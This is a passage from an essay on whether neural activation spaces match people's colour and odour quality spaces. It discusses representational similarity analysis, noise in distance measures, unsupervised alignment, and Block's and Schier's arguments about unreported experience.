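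In 1986 the connectionist David Rumelhart and his colleagues had suggested something similar without requiring stability. They linked the contents of consciousness to activity averaged over a few hundred milliseconds, which would allow experience in a network that is still changing. If they are right, a researcher building an activation space should average each neuron's firing over that period. On O'Brien and Opie's view, the researcher should instead use only the moments when firing rates are steady. Because real neurons fire irregularly even when a stimulus doesn't change, the researcher would also need a rule for how much variation to allow.

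According to O'Brien and Opie, consciousness has no single location, because each network produces its own part of experience. They cite the neuroscientist Semir Zeki's account of a patient who lost the ability to see motion after damage outside the primary visual cortex. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, although the rest of her vision seemed normal. The case shows that seeing motion depends on the damaged region. It doesn't show that the region produces the experience by itself, because the damage would also stop it from sending signals to any other area needed for the experience.

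The theory also implies that every stable pattern is conscious, so O'Brien and Opie have to explain experiments that seem to show otherwise. In a 1972 experiment, volunteers paraphrased ambiguous sentences played to one ear while the other ear heard words that favoured one meaning. These words influenced the paraphrases, although the volunteers could report nothing systematic about them afterwards. O'Brien and Opie reply that the volunteers' attention may have shifted briefly to the other ear, and that the effect disappeared in experiments that controlled attention better. Hesse and Tsao's results in monkeys are harder to explain, because the monkeys' face cells also responded to the suppressed picture. O'Brien and Opie would have to deny that the pattern for the suppressed picture was stable, or accept that the monkeys experienced both pictures.

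They deny that a network simulated on a digital computer has experiences, because the simulation contains only numbers that describe a pattern of activation. They compare it to a simulated hurricane, which is not a hurricane. A brain and a perfect simulation of it would have identical activation spaces, so if their theory is true, the space alone couldn't show whether a system has experiences. It could only help to describe the experiences of a system that has them.

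In 2009 Schier proposed looking for evidence that phenomenal qualities are identical with neural activation, and Carruthers and colleagues based their first method on this proposal. The method assumes only that experiences are alike to the extent that certain patterns of activity are alike, which is a weaker claim than O'Brien and Opie's full theory.

### Comparing networks that share no units

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, restate a 1992 objection to Churchland's account of meaning that also affects any comparison of two brains. If concepts are positions in a space, two people can share a concept only if their spaces have the same dimensions. But people differ in what they know. Only someone who has heard of Guadalajara can place Nebraska on a scale of distance from it. To decide whether two people's concepts of Nebraska are similar, we would need to know which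 dimensions matter and which of them mean the same in both people, which is the problem of sameness of meaning that the theory was supposed to solve.

A version of this problem arises even between networks that do the same task. A value of 0.9 on the first unit of one network has no particular counterpart in another, because the second may have different weights and a different number of units. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed comparing the distances between patterns instead of their coordinates. Suppose a second network has only two hidden units and represents red as (0.1, 0.1), orange as (0.2, 0.3) and green as (0.9, 0.9). The distances between these patterns are almost identical to those in the three-unit network above, even though the coordinates are very different.

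| Pair | Three-unit network | Two-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Orange and green | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Red and green | 1.14 | 1.13 |

Shifting, rotating or reflecting a whole space doesn't change the distances in it. Laakso and Cottrell correlated the two sets of distances, and a correlation is also unaffected by differences in overall scale.

The researchers tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample had light measurements at 12 points in the spectrum. The researchers coded the samples in four ways, which they compared to species with different sense organs. One code expressed the measurements as decimals, one as binary digits and one as smooth bumps of activity. The fourth used only each sample's number in the list, not its light measurements. For each code, they trained five networks with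 three hidden units each and different random starting weights.

Distances correlated at more than 0.87 between networks that used the same code, and at more than 0.8 between networks that used different codes based on the light. Correlations were somewhat lower between networks whose codes were based on the light and those that received only list numbers. In a fuller study published in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell varied the size of the hidden layer from one unit to ten and found that all networks with at least three hidden units arranged the colours in much the same way.

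Some of this agreement was present before training, because the decimal and bump codes correlated with each other at nearly 1, and the binary code correlated with both at about 0.6. The list numbers were almost uncorrelated with the other codes, so they provide a better test, although the list was ordered by colour and its numbers gave some clue to the category. The task also makes agreement more likely. Suppose two networks each group their reds, yellows, greens, blues and purples into five tight clusters, all equally far apart. Their distances would correlate almost perfectly, yet neither network would represent red as closer to yellow than to green. A quality space includes these relative similarities, so a high correlation across clusters isn't enough to show that two systems share one.

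Even networks trained on the same task can develop different activation spaces. When Townsend extended the method to other networks, those that sorted colours developed consistent arrangements, but the arrangement of face categories could vary between networks.

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore replied that it answers a different question, because the dimensions of a neural space are neurons, whereas those of a semantic space are properties such as having a wide nose, and two brain states can be similar without having similar contents. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* also argues that the simulations can't solve the problem of differences in background knowledge. This seems right as a point about meaning, because the networks all learned the same five categories from the same samples, so none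 had information about something the others had never encountered.

The reply is less of a problem for the study of phenomenal qualities. A researcher who compares a person's colour experiences with that person's brain activity doesn't have to know what each neuron means, because the researcher can use the colour on the screen to match each experience to a pattern of activity. The researcher still has to show that similar experiences go with similar patterns, since this doesn't follow from the fact that the brain is physical.

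Choosing the dimensions remains a practical problem. Fodor and Lepore note that a map of faces would no longer predict which faces look alike if it used the weight of each face's owner instead of the width of the nose. A similar problem can arise with neurons. Suppose the three-unit network gains a fourth unit that tracks alertness, and its activity happens to be 0.9 for orange and 0.2 for red and green. The distance from red to orange then rises from 0.22 to 0.73, although neither colour looks any different.

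### Neurons, voxels and electrodes

Neuroscientists can't measure every unit of a brain exactly, as Laakso and Cottrell could with the hidden units of their networks. They also have to decide what to use as a unit. In *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, Smith (2026) says the dimensions of a neural space can be the firing rates of single neurons, the electrical fields around groups of neurons or the signals from a brain scanner. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) point out that it is hard to pair the units of a model with recorded cells or scanner signals. Their method avoids this pairing by comparing dissimilarity matrices.

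Firing rates are closest to the original idea, but researchers can record them from only a tiny fraction of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain. A standard Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle about as wide as a hair, records from 384 sites at once and usually picks up a few hundred neurons. Researchers have used microscopes to follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but they had to make the cells glow when active and replace part of the skull with a window.

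A small sample can be enough if the differences between patterns are spread across many neurons. If a third of the neurons in an area distinguish red from green, 200 neurons chosen at random will include about 67 that do. If only one neuron in a thousand does, the sample will miss them all about 82% of the time, and the two colours will seem to produce the same pattern. Real samples also aren't random, because a probe records only nearby cells and picks up active ones more easily than quiet ones.

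Brain scanners divide the whole brain into small blocks called voxels, each typically containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. They measure changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds. Because each voxel gives one combined signal for all its neurons, differences between those neurons can be lost. If one neuron fires at 1 for red and 0 for green, and its neighbour does the opposite, the two colours are 1.41 apart in the space of neurons. In the voxel they are zero apart, because the average is 0.5 for both. Scanners can distinguish colours only because neurons with different preferences are not perfectly mixed.

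To test O'Brien and Opie's theory directly, researchers would have to follow most of the neurons in a network fast enough to see when it settled. Scanners are too slow for this, and probes sample too few cells. Scalp electrodes can follow changes within milliseconds, but each one picks up a mixture of signals from a large part of the brain.

### Noise makes short distances longer

The recorded pattern varies from one presentation of a colour to the next, even if the colour looks the same each time. Two recordings of the same red will therefore be some distance apart, although the true distance is zero. If the noise in each unit is independent with standard deviation σ, it adds on average 2nσ² to the squared distance between two patterns across *n* units.

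In the example with three units, noise of 0.1 adds 2 × 3 × 0.1² = 0.06. This changes the distances as follows:

- red to orange: from √0.05 = 0.22 to about √0.11 = 0.33
- red to green: from √1.29 = 1.14 to about √1.35 = 1.16

The short distance grows by almost half and the long one by only 2%. Noise in a brain area therefore tends to make neighbouring colours look less similar than they are, and all the distances more equal. If we average over 20 presentations of each colour, the noise adds only 0.003.

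Researchers can also remove the bias by splitting the data. They find the difference between the red and orange patterns separately in each half, multiply the two results unit by unit, and add up the products. Suppose the true difference is (0.1, −0.2, 0), and the two halves give (0.2, −0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.3, −0.1). The sum is 0.02 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.04, close to the true squared distance of 0.05. Squaring the differences within each half would instead give 0.06 and 0.11. Because the noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, it cancels out on average. The estimate can be negative when two patterns are nearly identical, even though a real distance can't be. These negative values are useful because they keep noise from always appearing as a difference.

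### Choosing a measure of distance

The formula used so far, called Euclidean distance, counts a change in the overall level of activity as a difference. Correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, is unaffected by such a change. Suppose a bright red light produces the activity (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and a dim red light produces exactly half that, (0.45, 0.05, 0.1). By Euclidean distance, the bright red is 0.46 from the dim red and only 0.22 from orange. By correlation distance, it is 0 from the dim red and 0.04 from orange, so its nearest neighbour changes from orange to the dim red. Correlation distance makes sense if the overall level depends on something irrelevant, such as how awake the person is, but it discards part of the experience if the level is part of what makes a light look bright.

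A third kind of measure takes the reliability of the units into account. A difference of two spikes a second matters more in a neuron whose rate varies by one spike a second from trial to trial than in one whose rate varies by ten. Before calculating distances, researchers can rescale the data so that the noise is equal in every direction. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that the full distance matrix then captures the information available in any weighted sum of the units' activity (a linear projection).

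This is a good choice for finding out which stimuli another part of the brain could tell apart, provided that the noise comes from the brain. If much of it comes from the scanner, the rescaled distances partly reflect the scanner's noise. Even with perfect recordings, the distances would measure how easy two patterns are to tell apart, which, as with just noticeable differences, may not match how different the two experiences seem.

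Researchers don't agree on a standard measure for comparing neural activity. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the computational literature as "hopelessly replete with competing methods." A researcher who tries them all will probably find one that makes the neural map look like the quality space, even if the resemblance is partly luck. The researcher can guard against this by choosing the measure in advance, or choosing it on one set of stimuli and testing it on another.

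### What a simpler map leaves out

Neural activity usually varies along far fewer dimensions than there are units, partly because the activity of connected neurons tends to rise and fall together. Researchers often find these dimensions with principal component analysis. It first finds the direction in which the patterns vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers keep the first few directions and drop the rest. Kob describes a study in which researchers reduced data from visual area V4 in this way, and the patterns for eight evenly spaced hues formed a ring like the colour circle.

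Activity can vary little along a direction that matters. Suppose one unit's activity is 10 for bright colours and 0 for dark ones, while another's is 1 for green and 0 for red. Across bright and dark versions of the two colours, the first principal component accounts for 99% of the variation. A map that keeps only this component puts bright red and bright green at the same point. Kob also warns that researchers decide how many dimensions to keep, and that the brain may not use the dimensions they find.

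Even on a map with few dimensions, it can be unclear how to measure distance. If eight hues are evenly spaced on a ring with a radius of 1, opposite hues are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the ring. For neighbours, the distances are nearly the same, at 0.77 and 0.79. Activity patterns in the middle of the ring may never occur, which is a reason to measure along it. Only people's similarity judgements can show which distance better matches how different opposite hues look to them.

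Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, explore summaries that rely less on exact distances between activity patterns and more on topology, roughly which patterns are neighbours. These summaries are meant to be robust to noise and to the peculiarities of individual brains. They could show that two brains both arrange hues in a ring. But the more they leave out exact distances, the less they can show whether orange looks much closer to red than to yellow for one person and halfway between them for another.

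### How far the method is testable now

In 2019 Carruthers and colleagues wrote in *How to operationalise consciousness* that the prediction of matching spaces was "not currently testable". They meant the strict prediction that each quality space has an isomorphic activation space, built from the firing rates of particular neurons, with a point for every experience and a matching relation for every relation between experiences. This still can't be tested in humans, because nobody can record all the neurons that might contribute to a person's experience of colour, or say in advance which of them belong in the space. Noise would also prevent anyone from showing that every relation matches exactly, however many neurons they recorded.

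A weaker prediction, that the two maps resemble each other more than expected by chance, was already testable in 2019. Researchers had been comparing patterns of activity this way since at least 2008, and could use people's similarity judgements as one of the maps. Carruthers and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic about the general approach, although they were right about their own version of it.

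Newer probes and microscopes have improved neural maps mainly in animals, whereas the best quality spaces come from people. A mouse can't rate how similar two colours look, and training an animal to compare colours brings back the need for a deliberate response. Researchers can record single neurons in people, but mostly in patients who need electrodes or brain surgery for medical reasons, and the treatment determines where they can record. To test the strict prediction, researchers would need both detailed similarity judgements from a person and recordings from a large share of that person's relevant neurons.

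## Testing whether the two spaces match

The strict prediction is that the two spaces match exactly. A function *f* assigns each experience in the quality space its own pattern in the activation space. Whenever experience *x* is more like *y* than like *z*, the pattern *f*(*x*) must be closer to *f*(*y*) than to *f*(*z*). A stronger version also requires the distances to be proportional, so if one pair of colours looks twice as different as another, its patterns must be twice as far apart.

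A single exception would refute either version, and real data always contain exceptions. For example, 93 colours make 129,766 sets of three, and each set allows three of these comparisons. If noise reversed 1% of the comparisons, there would be nearly 4,000 exceptions.

A one-to-one match is probably also too strict a requirement. Brains lose cells and form new connections, so the same experience of red could go with a slightly different pattern of activity next year. Several patterns may then correspond to one experience, and the differences between them don't matter. Kob adds that researchers can seldom write down an exact mapping between the two spaces. They usually settle for structural similarity, which comes in degrees. They then test a claim like Fleming and Shea's, that the distance between two patterns of neural activity explains how similar the corresponding experiences seem.

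### Comparing two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how well two dissimilarity matrices agree. Suppose a researcher records brain activity for the same four colours in the volunteer whose judgements put neighbours on the colour circle 1 apart and opposites 1.4 apart. The researcher then calculates the distances between the activity patterns within each of two brain regions. Each pair of colours now has three distances, one from the volunteer's judgements and one from each region.

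| Pair | Judged difference | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Yellow and green | 1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Green and blue | 1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Blue and red | 1 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Red and green | 1.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Yellow and blue | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The researcher correlates the column of judgements with the column for each region. The correlation is 0.99 for region A and −0.99 for region B, where red is closer to green than to yellow.

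A computer program could still identify the colours equally well from either region, because the closest patterns are about 2 apart in both. If noise moves a pattern along the line between two colours with a standard deviation of 0.5, the program will choose correctly between colours 2 apart about 98% of the time. Decoding depends on whether the patterns differ by more than the noise, whereas RSA depends on which patterns differ most.

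A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the distances are in proportion. If neighbouring colours were 10 apart in some brain region and opposite colours 10.1, the correlation with the judgements would be perfect, although all four colours would be almost equally far apart. Many researchers correlate only the rank order of the distances, which is even more tolerant of mismatched proportions. This tolerance is useful because noise lengthens all the distances, but it means researchers should also look at the distances themselves.

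Researchers test whether a correlation could be due to chance by shuffling the colour names in one table many times and counting how often the match is as good as the original. Four colours are too few for this test. There are 24 ways to assign four names to the corners of a square, and eight of them give the same distances, so about one shuffle in three produces a perfect match. With eight hues evenly spaced around a ring, only 16 of the 40,320 possible orders produce a perfect match, or one in 2,520.

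### How good the match could be

Noise limits the correlation even if the two spaces match. Suppose a researcher records the same region twice and the two tables of distances correlate at 0.36. A perfectly measured quality space that matched the region would then correlate with either table at only about √0.36 = 0.6. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling, and a result of 0.5 would be close to it.

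Researchers can also estimate a ceiling from the differences between people. Xu (2025), in *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia*, did this by correlating each person's table with the average of everyone else's. A high ceiling of this kind means that people's tables are similar, but the similarity might come from something other than colour. For example, if the yellow patch was slightly brighter than the others, everyone's visual cortex could be responding to the brightness.

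### Matching without labels

In RSA, the researcher specifies which pattern goes with red. A harder test, which Kawakita and colleagues used to compare groups of people, leaves out these labels and matches the two spaces using only the distances.

Suppose a volunteer judges red and orange to be 1 apart, orange and green 3, and red and green 4. A brain region has three unlabelled patterns, with *p* and *q* 4.1 apart, *q* and *r* 1.1, and *p* and *r* 2.9. If *q* is red, *r* is orange and *p* is green, each distance is off by 0.1 and the squared errors add up to 0.03. If *p* is red, *q* is orange and *r* is green, they add up to 14.43. The first assignment also has a smaller total than the other four, so the distances are enough to label the patterns.

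With three colours, a computer can try all six assignments. With 93 there are about 10¹⁴⁴, so researchers use a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It searches for a table of matching weights, Γ, that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items *i* and *j* in one space, D′ₖₗ is the distance between items *k* and *l* in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the weight given to matching *i* with *k*. The weights can be fractions, so red can match partly with red and partly with orange. Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues (2025), in *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport*, explain that no efficient method is known to find the exact minimum in general, and that a search can get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran 200 searches for each pair of colour spaces and kept the result with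 the smallest error. They used the colour names only afterwards, to count the correct matches.

Their simulations also showed that the correlation between two spaces doesn't determine how accurately they can be matched. In pairs of artificial spaces that all correlated at about 0.7, the proportion of correct matches ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, found something similar in real brains. They used recordings from mice that had viewed 118 natural scenes, and combined the mice into two groups. In the primary visual cortex, the computer correctly matched 93.6% of the scenes between the groups. In the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, the two groups' tables of distances correlated at about 0.4, but the computer correctly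 matched only 2.8% of the scenes, compared with 0.85% expected by chance.

A partial failure to match can be informative. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared how people judged materials by eye with how they described them. The two structures matched by broad category but not item by item, which a single correlation wouldn't have revealed.

Neither Kawakita and colleagues nor Takeda and colleagues used the label-free test to compare people's colour judgements with brain activity. The test can be stricter than that comparison requires, because the experimenter knows which colour was on the screen. The brain region only has to preserve the similarities between colours, even if those similarities alone don't show which colour is red. Eight evenly spaced hues would always fail the test because they form a symmetrical ring.

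### Eight colours in the visual cortex

The best-known evidence for a match comes from brain scans. Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, scanned five people as they viewed coloured rings for 1.5 seconds at a time. The rings came in eight hues that were equally light, equally far from grey and evenly spaced in CIELAB, a standard colour space designed so that colours the same distance apart look about equally different. While the rings were shown, participants did a separate task that didn't require them to judge the colours. They watched a stream of black and white letters in the middle of the screen and pressed a button whenever a white K was followed by a black one.

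A computer program learned to identify the hues using all but one of the scanning runs and was tested on the remaining one. With everyone's data combined, it was right 93% of the time from activity in the primary visual cortex (V1) and 73% from activity in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. Chance was 12.5%. Accuracy was much lower when each person's data were analysed separately, averaging 56% in V1 and 33% in V4.

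Brouwer and Heeger then used principal component analysis to plot the patterns on a flat map. In V4, the hues formed a rough circle in the right order. VO1, an area next to V4, produced a similar circle with one hue out of place. In V1, patterns from repeated presentations of the same hue clustered more tightly than in V4, but neighbouring clusters often belonged to hues that don't look alike. Like region B, V1 has patterns that distinguish the colours without preserving their similarities.

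Brouwer and Heeger also scored each area on how well it preserved the order of the hues. For each hue, they checked whether the two nearest clusters belonged to its two neighbours on the colour circle, so the maximum score was 16 correct neighbours. V4 and VO1 scored highest. The motion area MT+ also scored fairly well, but they dismissed this result because its clusters all lay near the centre of the map, where small random differences can determine which clusters are nearest.

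In another test, they left one hue out of the training data and tried to identify that hue from the pattern it produced. This should work if, for example, the pattern for orange lies between those for red and yellow. Average accuracy fell from 81% for familiar hues to 45% for new ones in V1, but hardly changed in V4.

Noise is unlikely to explain the missing circle in V1, since the hues were easiest to identify there. Brouwer and Heeger suggest that V1 activity more closely resembles the signals from the eye, which reflect differences between the responses of different types of cone cell. When they simulated such signals, the hues were again easy to identify but out of order. Two greens that look alike can produce quite different cone signals. Brouwer and Heeger call this explanation tentative because the simulation reproduced only some features of the V1 data.

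The participants were attending to the letters, so the circle in V4 can't have come from comparing or naming colours. But because they never judged the colours, the experiment compared their brain activity with a standard colour space rather than with their own quality spaces. It also varied only hue, so it doesn't show whether V4 represents differences in lightness and saturation as people experience them.

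### Recordings from monkeys

Because these results come from voxels, the circle might depend on how different cells happen to be mixed within each voxel. Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, tested single cells in and around V4. They analysed 300 cells from "globs", millimetre-sized patches that respond strongly to colour, and 181 from the tissue between them. Two monkeys kept their eyes on a spot while the experimenters showed 45 hues at three levels of brightness.

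The responses of both groups of cells arranged the colours somewhat like a standard human colour space, and the match was stronger for the glob cells. The arrangement therefore doesn't depend on averaging the activity of neurons within voxels. However, the colours were as vivid as the screen could make them, so some hues were more saturated than others, and the cells may have responded partly to that difference.

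Bohon and colleagues used a human colour space because monkeys and humans have similar thresholds for detecting colours. The monkeys themselves didn't judge how similar the colours looked. The choice is reasonable, but similar thresholds don't guarantee that large colour differences look the same to both species. Bohon and colleagues also hope eventually to use neural recordings to better define a perceptually uniform colour space. The corrected space might be more accurate, but its match with the same neurons would no longer be independent evidence.

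*Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* reports another experiment on macaques, which used images of activity on the surface of the brain. A program could identify eight hues from V1, V2 or V4, but did better with V4 than with V1 in every monkey. Brouwer and Heeger found the reverse, so the ranking of areas by decoding accuracy seems to depend on the species or the recording method.

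### Later studies of people

In 2013 Brouwer and Heeger found that a task can change the neural map. When people sorted colours into categories, the patterns in V4 and VO1 formed clearer groups than when they were attending to something else. The colours may have looked more distinct to people who were sorting them, or the patterns may have changed to help them choose an answer. If researchers scan people while they judge similarity, the neural map could match the judgements partly because it reflects the task.

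*A neuroimaging dataset during sequential color qualia similarity judgments* (Hirao et al., 2025) makes it possible to separate the two. It contains scans of 35 people who compared pairs of colours from a set of nine and gave no report on half of the trials. Unlike Brouwer and Heeger's experiment, it includes both brain activity and similarity judgements from the same people.

Xu analysed scans from 20 of these people, but compared them with artificial vision models, not with the participants' judgements. The average brain tables had no clear colour circle, with or without a report. Xu attributes this to the way biological vision processes opposing colours. A simpler explanation is that the analysis covered the whole brain and kept the voxels that responded most strongly to the colours overall, which may not be the ones that distinguish one colour from another. The models' average correlations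 with the brain tables were also close to zero, at 0.020 without a report and −0.010 with one. The result is therefore weak evidence against a colour circle in V4, and Xu recommends analysing each visual area separately.

According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recently aligned people's brain activity using their responses to black-and-white images. They could then use some people's colour responses to identify the colours another person was seeing. This suggests that different brains respond to colour in partly similar ways. But a program could succeed at this task if everyone's brain were organised like region B, so the finding doesn't show that the shared patterns match how similar the colours look.

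### Smell

Colour is an easy case because researchers largely agree on the shape of its quality space. Smells have been much harder to map, as Paßler and Doerig (2024) describe in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*. In 1916, Hans Henning proposed that odours form a prism with six primary odours at its corners. He and two collaborators chose the primaries partly by describing smells on a walk through a botanical garden. Participants then put unlabelled odours in order of similarity and removed any that didn't fit.

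Brain recordings could test the prism's predictions. An edge of the prism joins spicy and flowery odours, whereas the line from spicy to fruity cuts across it. If the prism is right and the brain preserves its distances, the patterns of brain activity for spicy and flowery odours should be closer together than those for spicy and fruity ones.

But a mismatch might only mean that the prism is wrong. Critics soon pointed out that Henning had no good statistical evidence for exactly six primaries, and researchers still disagree about how many dimensions smell has. RSA avoids part of this problem because it lets researchers compare people's judgements with brain activity without first deciding on a shape, though the judgements must still be consistent enough to compare.

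### The structural constraint

In 2021 the philosophers Fink, Kob and Lyre proposed a rule for using such comparisons, the structural similarity constraint. It requires the neural basis of a type of experience to share that experience's structure. So a brain area that processes colour but arranges the colours differently from experience can't be the basis of colour experience. Kob applies the constraint to Brouwer and Heeger's results and concludes that it rules out V1 but not V4.

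A mismatch can rule out a brain area as the basis of an experience, but a match is not enough to make it the basis. A digital camera, for example, stores colours in a form that preserves many of their similarities. Whether a match is evidence of consciousness is a separate question.

Even the exclusion of V1 depends on how researchers measure its structure. Brouwer and Heeger found some combinations of principal components in V1 that put the hues in roughly the right order. The best pair is weak evidence for a hidden colour circle, because it separated the hues poorly and explained less than 2% of the variation, compared with about 11% for the first two components. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to use the components that explain the most variation, and a small group of V1 cells could have a different structure from the area as a whole. The data therefore exclude the main pattern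 of activity in V1 more convincingly than every population of neurons within it.

Paßler and Doerig think researchers should also ask whether the brain uses the matching structure. They note that quality spaces come from people's behaviour, usually their reports. If these reports reveal the structure of experience, and a neural structure mirrors that experience, then the neural structure must influence the reports in a way that preserves the similarities. Otherwise the match could be a coincidence, as in the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill.

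If researchers could change V4's activity, they could test whether V4's circle is the source of the similarities people report, which correlation alone can't show. If it is, shifting V4's pattern for orange towards its pattern for red should make the person judge orange as more like red. If the judgements didn't change, V4's circle would probably not be the source. That result would be less decisive for someone who thinks people can have experiences they can't report, since the shift might change the experience without changing the report.

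### Matching colours place by place

Colour experience also has a spatial layout. Someone looking at a banana on a plate sees yellow in one place and white around it. In *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience*, Kozuch and Kok (2026) propose comparing this layout with the content of a neural system. They divide the visual field into small regions and list the hue and brightness that a person experiences in each. They then make the same list for the neural system, using the places and colours that its cells respond to.

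The two lists can differ in three ways. A neural system might represent colours in only part of the area the person sees, which Kozuch and Kok call a failure of region matching. It might also represent the wrong colour somewhere, or represent too much or too little spatial detail, which is a mismatch in grain. If people experience colours in blocks of 0.1 square degrees, a system that represents them in blocks of 0.5 is too coarse to be the basis of the experience, and one that uses blocks of 0.05 is too fine.

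Illusions are useful because they separate the colour people see from the light that reaches the eye. In the Titchener illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than it is. Suppose a disc 2 degrees wide looks 2.2 degrees wide. The person then sees the disc's colour between 1 and 1.1 degrees from its centre, where the screen contains only background. A neural system that represents the background there doesn't match the experience. This assumes the illusion makes the disc seem to fill more of the visual field, which is only one interpretation.

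Kozuch and Kok cite a 2023 study of an illusion in which colour seems to spread over a surface. Researchers could detect the illusory surface in activity from higher visual areas but not from V1 or V2, which counts against these early areas. However, another study found that illusory shapes increased activity in the corresponding parts of V1. V1 may therefore contribute to some aspects of illusory experience but not others.

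Comparing similarities and matching content would catch different faults.

| Fault in the neural system | Comparing similarities | Matching content |
|---|---|---|
| Red is closer to green than to yellow | Catches it | Can miss it if each colour has its own pattern |
| It covers only the centre of the visual field | Misses it if every patch appears in the centre | Catches it |
| It represents colours in blocks that are too large | Misses it if the patches are large | Catches it |
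| It follows the light on the screen during an illusion | Misses it if the experiment uses only ordinary patches | Catches it |

V1 is an example of the first fault. It represents different hues in precise locations, so it could pass Kozuch and Kok's test with ordinary coloured patches even though its hues are in the wrong order. Kozuch and Kok suggest recording colours as positions in CIELAB instead of as names. This would make the matches more precise, but it wouldn't catch the fault if researchers gave each pattern the CIELAB position of the colour that produced it. Researchers would also have to compare the distances between the patterns.

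Measuring the grain is difficult too. Kozuch and Kok suggest measuring it by the size of each cell's receptive field, the part of the visual field to which the cell responds. But a group of cells can represent finer detail than any one of them. If one cell responds from 0 to 2 degrees and another from 1 to 3, their joint activity can distinguish three zones, each 1 degree wide. Researchers therefore have to measure the grain of the whole population before they exclude a brain area for being too coarse.

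The method is easiest to apply in the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells usually respond to neighbouring places. The prefrontal cortex has a much less orderly map, so if researchers fail to find detailed colours there, they might just not know how to decode them. Kozuch and Kok accept that such a failure is weaker evidence against prefrontal theories of visual experience than a similar failure in the visual cortex would be against visual-cortex theories.

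## Whether a matching brain pattern shows experience that nobody reports

Suppose researchers have mapped how similar colours look to a volunteer and found a matching activation space in V4. They then flash an orange patch and cover it with a mask. The volunteer denies seeing any colour, but V4 produces the pattern that normally goes with orange. The volunteer may have experienced orange for a moment without being able to report it, or V4 may have processed the colour unconsciously. To use the activation space without reports, researchers need a way to choose between these interpretations.

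### Block's methodological puzzle

Researchers who study consciousness have to start with some cases where they are fairly sure that a person is conscious of a stimulus and others where they are fairly sure that the person isn't, based on what people say and do. But someone who says "orange" also has cognitive access to the colour, which means that the information is available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action. Each starting case therefore involves both experience and access, or neither. Brain activity that occurs in all the conscious cases could belong to experience or to access. Block called this problem the methodological puzzle.

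*The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness* (Phillips, 2018) sets out the "access hypothesis", the disputed claim that a state is conscious only if its content is available for a wide range of tasks without further processing. In 2012 Block bet that researchers would settle within ten years whether consciousness requires access. Six years later, Phillips found no consensus, and he thinks the experiments so far can't produce one.

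In one of these experiments, Vandenbroucke and colleagues showed participants a display of tilted rectangles for a quarter of a second. One second after it disappeared, a cue marked the place where one rectangle had been. A new display followed, and participants said whether that rectangle's tilt had changed. From the answers, the researchers estimated that participants had kept about ten rectangles in memory. When the cue came only after the new display had appeared, the estimate fell to just under six.

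Victor Lamme's group and Block conclude that people experience more rectangles than they can access. Phillips accepts that the brain stored information about ten rectangles, but points out that most of it could have been unconscious until the cue selected one. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy about equally well in both conditions, which Vandenbroucke and colleagues took as evidence that the larger store was conscious. But participants rated their confidence only about the cued rectangle, which the cue had already made accessible.

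The puzzle also affects evidence for the opposite view. Ward and colleagues showed people rows of coloured letters and found that most had only a general sense of the colours in the rows they weren't asked about. Nobody noticed when the researchers shuffled those colours. This seems to show that people don't experience the individual colours, but someone who thinks they do would predict the same result, because people can't compare colours they haven't stored in memory.

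In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, Mckilliam separates this kind of problem from the older question of whether science can ever remove the mystery of consciousness. Researchers could ignore the mystery and still be unable to tell which theory is right.

### Schier's argument

Schier (2009), in *Identifying phenomenal consciousness*, considers whether a match between the two kinds of space could provide evidence that experience is independent of access. The proposal can be reconstructed as an argument with four premises:

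1. People's reports reveal the structure of their quality space.
2. An activation space in the brain matches it.
3. The best explanation of the match is that the qualities are identical with the patterns of activity.
4. If they are identical, they remain identical when the person stops reporting.

If all four premises are true, the pattern in V4 is evidence that the volunteer experienced orange, whatever the volunteer says. Schier explicitly defends the use of reports and the search for a match. The third and fourth premises supply what else the argument needs to reach its conclusion.

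### Whether calibrating by report is circular

The first premise seems to raise the puzzle again. If researchers learn what V4's patterns mean only from people who can report the colours they see, all their evidence comes from cases with access. It may seem, then, that this evidence could never show that someone without access had an experience.

Schier answers that two spaces can be the same thing even if we map them by different means. This is right as a general point. People first identified water by its look and taste, and chemists later identified the same substance by its molecules.

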